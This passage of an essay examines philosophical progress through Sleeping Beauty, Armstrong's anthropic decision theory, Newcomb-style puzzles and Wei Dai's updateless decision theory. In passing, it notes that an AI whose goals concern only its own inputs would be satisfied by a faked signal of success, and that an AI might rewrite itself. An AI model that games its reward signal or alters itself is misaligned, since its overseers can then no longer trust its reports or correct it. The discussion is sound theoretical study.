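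Chalmers's explanation starts from what he calls decisive arguments, which use only premises and inferences that nobody in the field can reject without giving up a great deal. Scientists and mathematicians have many such arguments for surprising conclusions. Philosophers mostly have arguments with a premise that opponents can reject fairly easily, so a good objection leads to a more sophisticated version of the old view. The exceptions tend to be negative, and Chalmers gives Gettier's argument as an example. The survey he later ran with Bourget suggests that even this argument is less decisive than he supposed.

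Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took that survey in both 2009 and 2020, and found that the balance of opinion had mostly moved by less than two percentage points. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out, but the result is consistent with philosophers seldom changing their minds. Some of the larger shifts in whole departments came from younger philosophers who had not taken part in 2009. Still, about 42 percent of respondents said that there is a lot of philosophical progress, 47 percent a little and 4 percent none. Only 23 percent of those invited completed the survey, however, and people with a low opinion of philosophy may be less inclined to answer its 50 questions.

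A common explanation for the disagreement in philosophy is that once people can settle a question, they stop calling it philosophy and call it physics, logic or economics. Chalmers accepts part of this but points out that the new sciences left some of the original questions open. Psychologists have done little to settle how mind and body are related, and linguists have not resolved the deepest questions about meaning. The explanation also doesn't account for why those questions in particular remain unsettled. These open questions are a problem for anyone who thought philosophers should break up questions for other fields to answer, because the part another science can handle may not be the part people most wanted answered.

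### The problems people remember

Anyone who looks back for problems that led to general methods will find them, because those are the problems people still write about. Norbert Meusnier, a French historian of mathematics, questions the usual retelling of the story of Pascal and Fermat in an article on Fermat's part in it (Meusnier 2009). People also tidy up the history of failures. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a "convenient fiction" that philosophers from Plato onward defined knowledge as justified true belief until Gettier refuted the definition. It says the definition was first spelled out in the twentieth century, by people attacking it. The same hindsight affects anyone choosing which past advances to withhold from an AI's training data as a test.

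Dai's list leaves out the searches for general methods that failed. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped in the seventeenth century for a symbolic language in which disputing philosophers could calculate who was right. In 1936 A. J. Ayer, whose definition of knowledge was one of Gettier's targets, proposed to dismiss whole areas of philosophy with a rule that a statement about the world has meaning only if observations bear on it. He had to repair the rule ten years later, and in 1949 Church showed that the repaired version counted practically any sentence as meaningful.

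It is fairer to start from lists of problems written before anyone knew the outcomes. Chalmers compares the 23 problems Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with those in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By his count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more. None of Russell's had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close. The lists are not equivalent, because Hilbert chose problems he thought mathematicians could solve, while Russell was writing an introduction for beginners, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain all of it.

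Researchers who now choose a subproblem because it looks tractable face a related danger. The Point's *Where the Light Is Better*, an essay about the 2020 survey, opens with the old joke about a drunk who drops his keys down the street but looks for them under a lamp because he can see better there. Pascal and Fermat also worked on a tractable problem, and they found something that insurers and statisticians could use. But Gettier's problem looked just as tractable in 1963, when the definition of knowledge seemed to need only one more condition.

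## Sleeping Beauty: replacing a question about probability with one about choice

On Sunday, researchers explain an experiment to Sleeping Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is. If the coin landed heads, that is her only awakening. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

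Adam Elga made the problem famous in 2000 by arguing that the answer is one third. David Lewis replied in 2001 that it is one half. Philosophers still disagree, but in 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to work out what Beauty should do without first deciding what she should believe.

### One half or one third

Lewis argues that Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however it landed. She was 50 percent confident of heads on Sunday, so she should still be 50 percent confident when she wakes.

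Elga divides Beauty's situation into three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no more reason to think it was Monday than Tuesday, so the two tails possibilities are equally likely. Now suppose she learns that it is Monday. The researchers do not need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then, and she should be 50 percent confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. The two Monday possibilities are therefore equally likely too. This makes all three possibilities equally likely, so the probability of heads is one third.

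Lewis gave a probability of ½ to the possibility that the coin lands heads and it is Monday, and ¼ to each of the tails possibilities. On his view, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should raise her confidence in heads to ½ ÷ (½ + ¼), or two thirds, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Some halfers find this absurd and keep her confidence at one half throughout, but then they have to give up the usual rule for revising probabilities on new evidence.

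Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the dispute. In a thousand runs, the coin lands heads about 500 times and Beauty wakes about 1,500 times, so heads is the right answer in half of the experiments and at a third of the awakenings. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which one her confidence should match.

New arguments keep appearing. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she is 50 percent confident of heads. Principles that Lewis's followers accept imply that her confidence should fall when she finds that someone has woken her today. Ackermans also criticises a defence of Lewis that Schwarz published in 2025.

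### Two rules for observers

Halfers and thirders usually rely on one of two general rules, which became standard through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Under the self-sampling assumption, people start from the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who exist in that world. Under the self-indication assumption, they reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, so a world with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. If each awakening counts as an observer, the first rule gives heads a probability of one half and the second gives it one third.

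The self-sampling assumption leads to the Doomsday argument. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity seems equally likely to die out after 200 billion births or after 200 trillion. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives is a thousand times more likely to be the 100-billionth if the total is 200 billion. Anyone born at about that point should therefore raise their confidence in the early end from 50 to 99.9 percent, even with no evidence about specific threats such as wars or asteroids.

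The rule also requires deciding who counts as a relevant observer, a group philosophers call the reference class. Beauty's answer changes if the class includes people outside the experiment, and nobody has a principled way to decide whom to include.

Thirders avoid the Doomsday argument because the longer history contains a thousand times as many observers, which exactly cancels the effect. But Bostrom devised an equally awkward case for them. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. On one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the other a trillion trillion trillion. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between the theories, a presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion trillion times as many observers and is therefore that many times more likely. Even if the experiment strongly favours the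 first theory, he will go on betting on the second. The self-indication assumption also breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite.

The trouble may be narrower than these cases suggest. The online essay *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* argues that people who know which person they are can treat their own existence like any other evidence, without a special rule, and that the result agrees with the self-indication assumption. The essay counts the Doomsday argument among these easier problems. Sleeping Beauty's problem is not one of them, because she can't tell which of two identical awakenings she is having.

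### What to pay for a coupon

Armstrong's response, set out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) and later revised, was to give Beauty a decision to make. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

Armstrong answers using only what halfers and thirders agree on. The coin is fair, so heads and tails each have a probability of ½ on Sunday, and Beauty does not revise this on waking. She also does not ask whether today is Monday or Tuesday. She has the same information at each awakening and reasons in the same way, so she will buy every time or not at all. Armstrong calls these decisions linked, and Beauty can therefore ignore any outcome in which she buys on Monday and refuses on Tuesday. She then chooses between always buying and never buying, according to which has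 the higher expected value by her own standards.

Suppose she is raising money for a cause, so every pound counts equally. If she buys, she loses x on heads. On tails she gains 1 − x twice. The expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive as long as x is below ⅔. She buys at the prices one would expect from a thirder.

Now suppose that she thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as different people, since neither will remember the other, and wants them to do well on average. On tails each of them gains 1 − x, so the average is also 1 − x. The expected gain is

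½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she buys only below ½, like a halfer.

At 60 pence, the first Beauty buys and the second refuses, though they agree about the coin, the drug and the number of awakenings. They disagree only about whether a gain that comes to two selves counts twice, so what began as a dispute about probability is now about values.

Selfishness is ambiguous in the same way. In a version with no Beauty on Sunday, the researchers create one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. The probability is ¼ that only Sleeping Beauty exists, ¼ that only Snow White does, and ½ that both do. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself, the outcome in a world with only Snow White doesn't matter to her, so her expected gain is ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and she pays up to ⅔. But she might also identify with whoever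 exists when there is only one of them, since that person would think exactly as she does. Then she counts the loss in both heads worlds and pays only up to ½.

Armstrong derives these results from three principles. First, an agent can commit herself to a later choice, unless she will forget the commitment or want something different by then. Second, how a problem came about does not matter if the options, probabilities and consequences are the same. Third, two problems that offer the same linked choices with the same payoffs require the same decision. He needs only the first principle for the cases of the cause and the average in the original story, the second where there is no Beauty on Sunday, and the third for selfish agents.

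### What happens to the paradoxes

The question of which reference class to use becomes a question of whom Beauty cares about. If she averages over only her own awakenings, she pays up to 50 pence. If she includes one outsider, the limit rises to 57 pence, and with ten outsiders it is 65. With a large population it approaches ⅔ of a pound. It is no longer mysterious that her behaviour depends on whom she includes, since people who care about different groups often make different choices.

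The presumptuous philosopher becomes less alarming too. Armstrong supposes that there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he collects only once if he is right about the large universe. A philosopher who adds up everyone's winnings accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all his copies win with him if the large universe is real. He can accept those odds without telling the physicists anything about their experiment.

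For the Doomsday argument, imagine two coupons that each pay £1 with a probability of ½. One pays if humanity survives a certain danger, and survival would make the total number of people ten times larger. The other pays on an unrelated coin toss. Someone who cares about average welfare should value the second coupon 5.5 times as much as the first, because a pound raises the average less when more people share it. This person seems to expect doom, even though they give survival even odds.

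Armstrong's treatment of these paradoxes is persuasive as an account of behaviour. It also works in some cases with infinitely many observers, where both older rules fail. It is less complete for agents who are not identical, where he relies on what he calls a self-confirming linking, a claim about how two agents' choices go together that comes true if both believe it. Suppose each awakened Beauty has an independent 50 percent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5 pence. They can still count on making the same choice at any price below 66⅔ pence or above 71⅔ pence, but not in between. Agents with opposed interests would also have to agree on how to divide what they gain by cooperating. Armstrong sets that problem aside, so his theory does not yet cover the two AI systems that were dividing $100 million.

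### One price, several beliefs

In Armstrong's calculation, Beauty counts what she gains at the other awakening as part of the result of her choice. Whether she may do so is disputed. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what an act causes, and buying a coupon on Monday does not cause a purchase on Tuesday. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considers everything the act is evidence for, and buying now is excellent evidence of buying at any other awakening. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares Beauty's bets to a game in which two clones each choose whether to open a box. Each does better by opening it, whatever the other does, so causal decision theorists open the box. But if both open they expect to lose $10, and if neither does they lose nothing, so evidential decision theorists leave it shut.

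The objection is weaker than it seems in the original story, because Beauty can make a resolution on Sunday that causes both of her later selves to buy. Even a causal decision theorist who is raising money for a cause would therefore resolve to buy at any price below ⅔. But when the researchers create the people from nothing, nobody exists beforehand to make the resolution, so Armstrong has to argue that these people should act as if somebody had made it.

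The dispute also makes it hard to read a person's beliefs from their bets. For a Beauty who adds up all her winnings, the highest acceptable price depends on her confidence in tails and on her decision theory:

| Confidence in tails on waking | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (halfer) | 50p | 67p |
| ⅔ (thirder) | 67p | 80p |

The evidential thirder pays the most because she counts the second awakening twice, first when she raises her confidence in tails and again when she doubles the winnings. Her expected gain is ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x, which is positive for any price x below 80 pence.

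In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that this is a weakness, using a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that a person finds attractive one by one but that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins her $15 if the coin lands heads and loses her $15 if it lands tails. At each awakening he offers a second bet, which loses her $20 on heads and wins her $5 on tails. (He adds a few cents to each bet so that she prefers it to nothing.) An evidential thirder accepts the second bet because, before the added cents, her expected loss of ⅓ × $20 equals her expected gain of ⅔ × $10. She then ends up about $5 poorer however the coin lands, since on heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice.

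A different pair of bets guarantees the causal halfer a loss. Bets of this kind cannot do the same to the causal thirder or the evidential halfer, who share the 67-pence limit. Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Armstrong drew almost the opposite lesson from the same pattern, arguing that if such different beliefs lead to the same bets, betting cannot show which belief is right, and this removes one of the main reasons for assigning a probability.

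Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since developed the pairing into a general account of agents who forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on that account and explains why it matters for AI. A driving assistant might have to forget a driver's past mistakes for privacy. A program might run as many copies that cannot communicate, or another agent might first simulate it to see whether it can be trusted. In each case the system must choose without knowing what it has done, or is doing, elsewhere.

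The best policy an agent could choose in advance passes the tests of both safe combinations, meaning that an agent who follows it never finds a reason to do something else at any single decision. But other policies can pass too, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, even for games only three moves deep. A fast method for finding it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Policies that pass the causal thirder's test are easier to find, because a program can search for them by making repeated small improvements. So Armstrong's method is easy to write down for a machine, but outside simple cases the machine may find only a policy that passes this test but isn't the best.

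The pairing has limits as well. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a variant of the problem in which evidential decision theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. In this variant, Beauty's information differs between awakenings only in some irrelevant way, such as the colour of the walls. Her choice at one awakening is still evidence of her choice at the other, but the halfer's protection was designed for awakenings that are exactly alike. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that if the payoffs from separate awakenings simply add up, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximizes her expected winnings, while a halfer sometimes does not. The philosopher James Shaw had already devised a game with other payoffs in which, he argued, the thirder chooses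 wrongly under either decision theory.

### Should beliefs follow bets?

After Beauty buys her coupon, she can still wonder how the coin landed. Armstrong's theory is designed to leave this question open. Anthony DiGiovanni, who did his research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks that it is a real question and that we shouldn't look to bets for the answer. His essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends the position in the table that is most open to objection, in which an evidential decision theorist also revises her beliefs on waking.

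DiGiovanni's main complaint is that Briggs's pairing makes beliefs about the world depend on a theory of choice, which has no bearing on how a coin landed. A person who is 60 percent sure of evidential decision theory would have to adjust their confidence in heads to match, and adjust it again if they became more selfish. He can think of no other subject in which people form beliefs this way.

DiGiovanni also denies that the Dutch book shows a mistake. If Beauty can make commitments on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and resolve to take only the first. If she can't, she has to act on what she believes when she wakes, which is that tails is likely enough to make the second bet worth taking. He doesn't think she has a reason to refuse that bet just because she would have preferred a different plan on Sunday.

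The same double counting can occur without sleep or drugs, in a case from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Someone is 50 percent sure of a mathematical claim, and a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time reports that it is true. Intuitively, they should now bet as if they were 99 percent sure. But suppose the universe is so large that it contains many copies of this person, all facing the same bet, and the person cares about all of them. If the claim is true, 99 times as many copies see the answer "true" as would if it were false. An evidential decision theorist who first updates to odds of 99 to 1, and then multiplies by 99 again to account for the copies, bets at 9,801 to 1. Christiano thinks this is clearly too high and that evidential decision theorists should stop updating. DiGiovanni sees no objection in principle to counting both the evidence and the copies.

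Refusing to update can go wrong too. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people stand in a room with their eyes closed. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. Anyone who then sees that they are wearing a red jacket may take a bet that pays, say, $6 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Beforehand, each person should want to refuse the bet, since they have a 1 in 20 chance of winning $6 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $1. Someone who updates on seeing the jacket thinks heads has a 1 in 11 chance, and still refuses. Someone who does not update keeps heads at one half and finds the bet very attractive, unless they also count the other nine people's losses as their own. A selfish person, or one who doubted that the others would choose alike, would not count those losses.

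Wei Dai replied to the essay that people often expect their later selves to know more but act against their present wishes. This gives them a reason to turn themselves into agents who stop updating, and AI systems that can rewrite themselves have the same reason. In the long run, Dai argued, almost every thinking moment in the universe may belong to such agents, and he found it strange that hardly anyone would be updating if updating is correct. DiGiovanni answered that those agents were bound by their predecessors and he was not, so it is unsurprising that his best choice differs from theirs. Dai replied that a person could decide at 40 to honour the commitments they would have made at 15 if they had known about the issue, and that decision theory gives them no basis for choosing one age over another. The two did not reach agreement.

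I find neither side's case complete, but DiGiovanni has the stronger argument on the narrower point. If several beliefs allow consistent betting, then consistent betting is a weak reason to choose one of them over the others. This does not weaken Armstrong's advice about coupons, because the only belief about the coin it depends on is its odds on Sunday.

DiGiovanni made a broader version of this criticism in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026). He imagines a friend who feels sure that he should play a new casino game, and who therefore assigns high probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins. Philosophers do something similar, he argues, when they start from a strong feeling about what to choose and then adopt whatever theory of belief or the self would justify it. Such feelings can point to reasons that people have overlooked, but those reasons then have to be convincing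 by themselves. Armstrong mostly passes this test, since he argues from principles that one can assess without knowing what they imply about coupons. His third principle is weaker by this standard, because he admits that a causal decision theorist could reject it and defends it partly as a deal that would benefit all selfish agents.

### When it helps to ask about the choice

Moving the dispute into ethics is progress only if the ethical question is easier or clearer. In the original story it is, because hardly anyone would average Beauty's winnings if they go into one bank account, so she should pay up to 67 pence. For newly created people, or for copies of an AI system, whether to add or average is as hard a question as the one it replaced, and it has no agreed test either. Even so, two people who used to argue about the probability of heads can now find out that they disagree about how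 much it matters that a second person gets a pound.

Replacing a question about probability with one about choice has already been useful elsewhere. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* starts with Sleeping Beauty, and Armstrong describes his own theory as the anthropic version of Dai's more general one. But both theories were developed for closely related puzzles, so a problem without copies or coin tosses would be a better test of "find the decision that depends on the answer".

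Asking what the answer is for works well on the ship of Theseus. Sailors gradually replace every plank of a ship, and a collector builds a second ship from the old planks. The puzzle is which ship is the original. An insurer who covers the ship at sea needs to know which one has been in continuous service. A museum that wants the timber Theseus stood on needs the one built from the old planks. Both know where every plank went, so once they have said what they need the answer for, there is nothing left to find out.

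Replacing the question with one about choice fails when the question is whether crabs feel pain. A cook is deciding whether to stun a crab before boiling it. Stunning takes a minute, which the cook considers worthwhile if the crab would otherwise suffer and a waste if it would not. The decision and the cook's values are both clear, but the cook still has to find out whether the crab would suffer.

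So the method works when everyone agrees on the facts that bear on the choice and differs only over how to describe them or what to value. An AI could apply it correctly if it could recognize such cases. That is easy with the ship and the crab. It is harder with Sleeping Beauty, because Armstrong thinks there is nothing to settle beyond the agreed facts, while DiGiovanni thinks there is a further question about what Beauty has reason to believe.

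## One decision theory for many puzzles

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first proposed in 2009, is related to Armstrong's approach to Sleeping Beauty but is more general. UDT is now a family of theories in which an agent chooses the best overall policy, judged by its prior beliefs, instead of the best act after each observation. Dai used it to answer Newcomb's problem, as well as a puzzle about cooperating with a copy of oneself and several others that had seemed to need separate treatment. If work on a few subproblems can yield a general lesson in philosophy, one would expect to see it here. Yet by 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

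### Two answers to Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick made it known in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

An evidential decision theorist values taking only the closed box at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, because choosing it is evidence that the million is there. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so they take only the closed box.

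A causal decision theorist answers that no choice made today can change what the predictor did yesterday. If p is the probability that the closed box contains the million, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A friend who could see into the box would always recommend taking both.

Each theory also gives advice in other cases that embarrasses its supporters. Suppose that a brain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and that smoking itself does no harm. Deciding to smoke is evidence of having the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it, even though not smoking would do nothing to prevent cancer.

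Causal decision theorists have more trouble with copies. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) includes a case in which police arrest a woman and her clone. If both confess, each spends five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each spends one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever the clone does, the woman shortens her sentence by confessing, so two causal decision theorists both confess and serve five years each. But they think alike and will almost certainly make the same choice, so by staying silent they would have served only one year each.

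### Paying after the coin has landed

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts what people will do, has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would hand over $100 on tails. Omega now explains all this to the player for the first time, asks for the $100, and will never come back.

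Judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the player now knows how the coin landed and gets nothing for the $100. Both kinds of decision theorist therefore refuse, though both would have wanted to be people who pay if someone had described the game beforehand. An AI in their position would have a reason to rewrite itself, which *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes as inherently risky.

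A reader of Nesov's essay suggested a more familiar version. A lottery company comes to a house with its last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. The owner is out, so a neighbour, Bob, buys one for the owner with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Other readers agreed that the owner owes Bob the $100. One of them objected that the owner has a reason to pay Bob that does not apply to Omega, since the two will go on living next to each other.

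UDT recommends paying Omega. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes the choice from the standpoint of S, the program that makes an AI's decisions. S receives a string containing all the AI's memories and observations, and returns an output. The universe is a larger program that runs S in one or more places. For each possible output, S works out how the larger program would run if S returned it, then picks the output with the best expected result. S keeps using its original probabilities, so even after the coin lands tails, it still gives heads a probability of one half when comparing outputs.

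The predictor does not have to be very good. If choosing to pay raises by d the probability that Omega foresees payment, the policy gains ½ × d × $10,000 and costs ½ × $100, so it is worth adopting as long as d is more than one percentage point.

An agent that never revises its probabilities can still act as if it had learned, because its policy can assign different acts to different observations. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. As someone draws the balls one at a time, S states the probability that each will be red and loses points for inaccuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state 5/10 for the first ball, then for the second 4/9 if the first was red or 5/9 if it was white. An agent that updated would state the same probabilities.

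Dai's first version chose the best output for the one input S had received. In 2010 he revised it to choose a whole policy. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B without communicating, and win only if they choose differently. A copy that considers only what to do on seeing "1" has no reason to prefer A or B, but an agent that chooses a policy can adopt "A if I am 1, B if I am 2".

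Another reader of Nesov's essay imagined "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the player meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33 percent. Defenders of UDT replied that Omega is the one who has actually appeared. But an updateless agent isn't supposed to change its policy based on who has appeared, so this reply works only if the agent's prior already made Omega more likely than No-mega. UDT's recommendations therefore depend heavily on the prior, and UDT has no rule for choosing one.

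### A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem of the absent-minded driver in 1997. A driver has to pass two intersections that look identical, and at the second he will not remember whether he has passed the first. If he exits at the first he gets 0, if he exits at the second he gets 4, and if he exits at neither he gets 1. Before setting out, he chooses a probability p of continuing at each intersection. His expected payoff is

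4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = ⅔, where it is 4/3.

The puzzle begins when he reaches an intersection and asks where he is. He passes the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips, so the probability that he is now at the first is 1/(1 + p). If he calculates his expected payoff from here by weighting the two locations accordingly, he gets

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

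which is highest when p is about 0.53. A driver who follows this second calculation averages about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33. It misleads him because it counts trips through both intersections twice, though each trip pays only once. Some philosophers nevertheless defend 0.53 as the rational choice for someone who has already reached an intersection.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defined rational choice at the intersection in a way that allows the driver to continue with probability ⅔, but their definition is more complicated than the original plan and in some problems also allows worse choices. Dai applied UDT to the driver a month after proposing it. The larger program runs S once or twice per trip, and S picks p = ⅔, which has the best average payoff. This calculation doesn't use the probability that the driver is at the first intersection. Dai acknowledged that this makes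 UDT less satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

The clones' problem has the same structure, except that the two runs of S happen in neighbouring cells. S can return "confess" in both or "stay silent" in both, so it compares five years in prison with one. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* adds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who reads faces well will take him to town only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay on arrival, when paying no longer benefits the hitchhiker.

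| Puzzle | Where the agent's reasoning affects the outcome | UDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | in the prediction and at the boxes | take the closed box alone |
| Clones | in both cells | stay silent |
| Counterfactual mugging | in the prediction on heads and the reply on tails | pay |
| Absent-minded driver | at one or both intersections | continue with probability ⅔ |
| Hitchhiker | in the driver's prediction and in town | pay |

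The lesion does not belong in this table because, unlike a predictor, it causes harm without examining the agent's reasoning. UDT can therefore recommend both leaving the $1,000 and smoking.

Dai wondered why experts as good as Aumann had not simply told the driver to stick to his plan. One of his guesses was that they were working on a single case, without the other known cases of this kind to solve alongside it. If he was right, researchers following the problem-first approach should collect related puzzles before trying to solve any of them.

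### The problems behind UDT

Dai's own *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) has ten entries, ending with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. It includes Sleeping Beauty and the broader question of how to reason when you don't know which observer you are. UDT turns both into questions about choice.

Two entries concern what an agent's goals and decisions are about. Some designs for an ideal AI have goals only about their own inputs, so a faked signal of success would satisfy those goals. A UDT agent's goals are about how the larger program runs, and a faked signal does not achieve them. Dai also wanted to know what a decision is and which consequences count. In UDT, an agent decides what its program returns, and everything that follows logically from this counts.

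Other entries concern how to choose if all possible worlds exist, or if the universe does things that no computer could. UDT lets an agent care about many worlds at once, weighted by how much each matters. The list also includes the idea that people can't experience their own deaths because quantum physics always leaves a branch in which they survive. One reader objected that causal and evidential decision theorists can handle this well once they have decided how much they care about each branch. Dai replied that UDT had helped him understand what decisions are. Before that, he had considered the idea that people choose which branch their consciousness continues into.

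Dai's remaining puzzle, logical uncertainty, is how a machine should act when the best choice depends on an unproved mathematical claim. UDT doesn't solve it. The 2009 essay assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the necessary beliefs, which Dai described as a placeholder for an open problem. He called translating human preferences into preferences about programs a second open problem. An AI could therefore follow UDT in small cases like the driver's, where a programmer can write the world in a few lines, but the written method is incomplete for complicated real-world cases.

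A sceptical reader of the list thought philosophers had invented most of these difficulties. An engineer who connects two robot arms to identical controllers treats the controllers as a single variable and never worries whether one causes the other to move. Dai asked whether the reader would also dismiss Aristotle's work on logic, or John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The engineer's shortcut gives the right answer for the clones, but it works because somebody already knows that the controllers are identical, and much of the difficulty in decision theory concerns agents that are only roughly alike. Another reader compared UDT to an elegant program and a patched version of causal decision theory to an ugly one that works. This reader leaned towards the elegant one, because a decision theory has to handle new challenges without breaking.

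### How entangled are these problems?

The list suggests that nobody can finish decision theory, anthropics or logical uncertainty without the other two. Decision theory clearly depends on logical uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both work out 123 × 456. Someone who knows how both machines work, but not the product, sees 56,088 on the first and knows at once what the second shows, though no signal has passed between the machines. An agent's choice is related in the same way to a clone's choice or a good prediction, so the agent needs beliefs about unfinished calculations before it can compare its options.

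The theory also has to specify how much mathematics an agent takes for granted. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that judges policies as if it didn't know the digit will pay, while one that starts out knowing the digit is odd will see only a loss. With a coin, the moment before the toss is a natural starting point, but mathematical facts have no such moment, and researchers disagree about which state of ignorance an agent should reason from.

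The dependence is much weaker in the other direction. A mathematician can give odds on a digit of π without a theory of how to respond to predictors, and MIRI's later work on logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without settling which decision theory is right. Whether anthropics depends on decision theory is more disputed, since Armstrong treats anthropics as a question about choice and DiGiovanni does not. So researchers can study logical uncertainty by itself, though they cannot finish work on decision theory without progress on it.

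### Why one idea fits so many puzzles

If Dai has found part of a common core of philosophy, UDT should also help with questions that involve no copies, predictors or forgetting, and there is little sign that it does. It does not define knowledge or determine which animals can suffer, and it takes an agent's values as given. Dai has pointed out that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, and that people do not have a great record of solving ethical problems.

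The cases in the table share a smaller core that explains more, which is that one piece of reasoning affects the outcome in more than one place. Theories that treat each choice as a separate event miss this. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* instead attributes these puzzles to a consideration outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self, and reaches the same recommendations. This fits the driver, who made a plan before setting out, and the hitchhiker, who would have promised to pay. It fits clones less well if somebody creates them both from nothing, because they have no past selves to cooperate with.

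Selection could also produce the pattern. Dai compiled his list after noticing how often he had written that UDT was a step towards solving some problem, and he would not have written that about a problem UDT didn't help with. But selection can't explain the absent-minded driver problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein devised for their own purposes 12 years before UDT existed. The best explanation is that a small family of formal problems shares a real common core, and selection makes the family look larger than it is. UDT offers a general lesson within that family but has so far contributed little to work on problems outside it.

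### Dai's second thoughts

In 2023 Dai reassessed the theory. In the early days, he wrote, UDT had looked like a clear advance because it elegantly solved several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. He now thought that this line of research had mainly shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised. His open problems include these:

- People seem to care about themselves in particular, even compared with an exact copy. Copies with such values want different things and would want to change one another. UDT avoids the problem by assuming that agents have no such values.
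- The seller's system in the negotiation over $100 million gained by committing first. Agents that reason about one another may race to commit at ever earlier stages of their thinking, before they have considered what could go wrong.
- If anthropic reasoning is really a matter of preference, it is unclear where the preferences come from.
- Games between UDT agents are generally more confusing than games between causal decision theorists.
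- UDT agents can read their own code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should estimate how closely their choices match those of others. One reader answered that people already do this roughly when they vote because others like them are deciding whether to vote too.
- Nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a program returned something that it does not in fact return.

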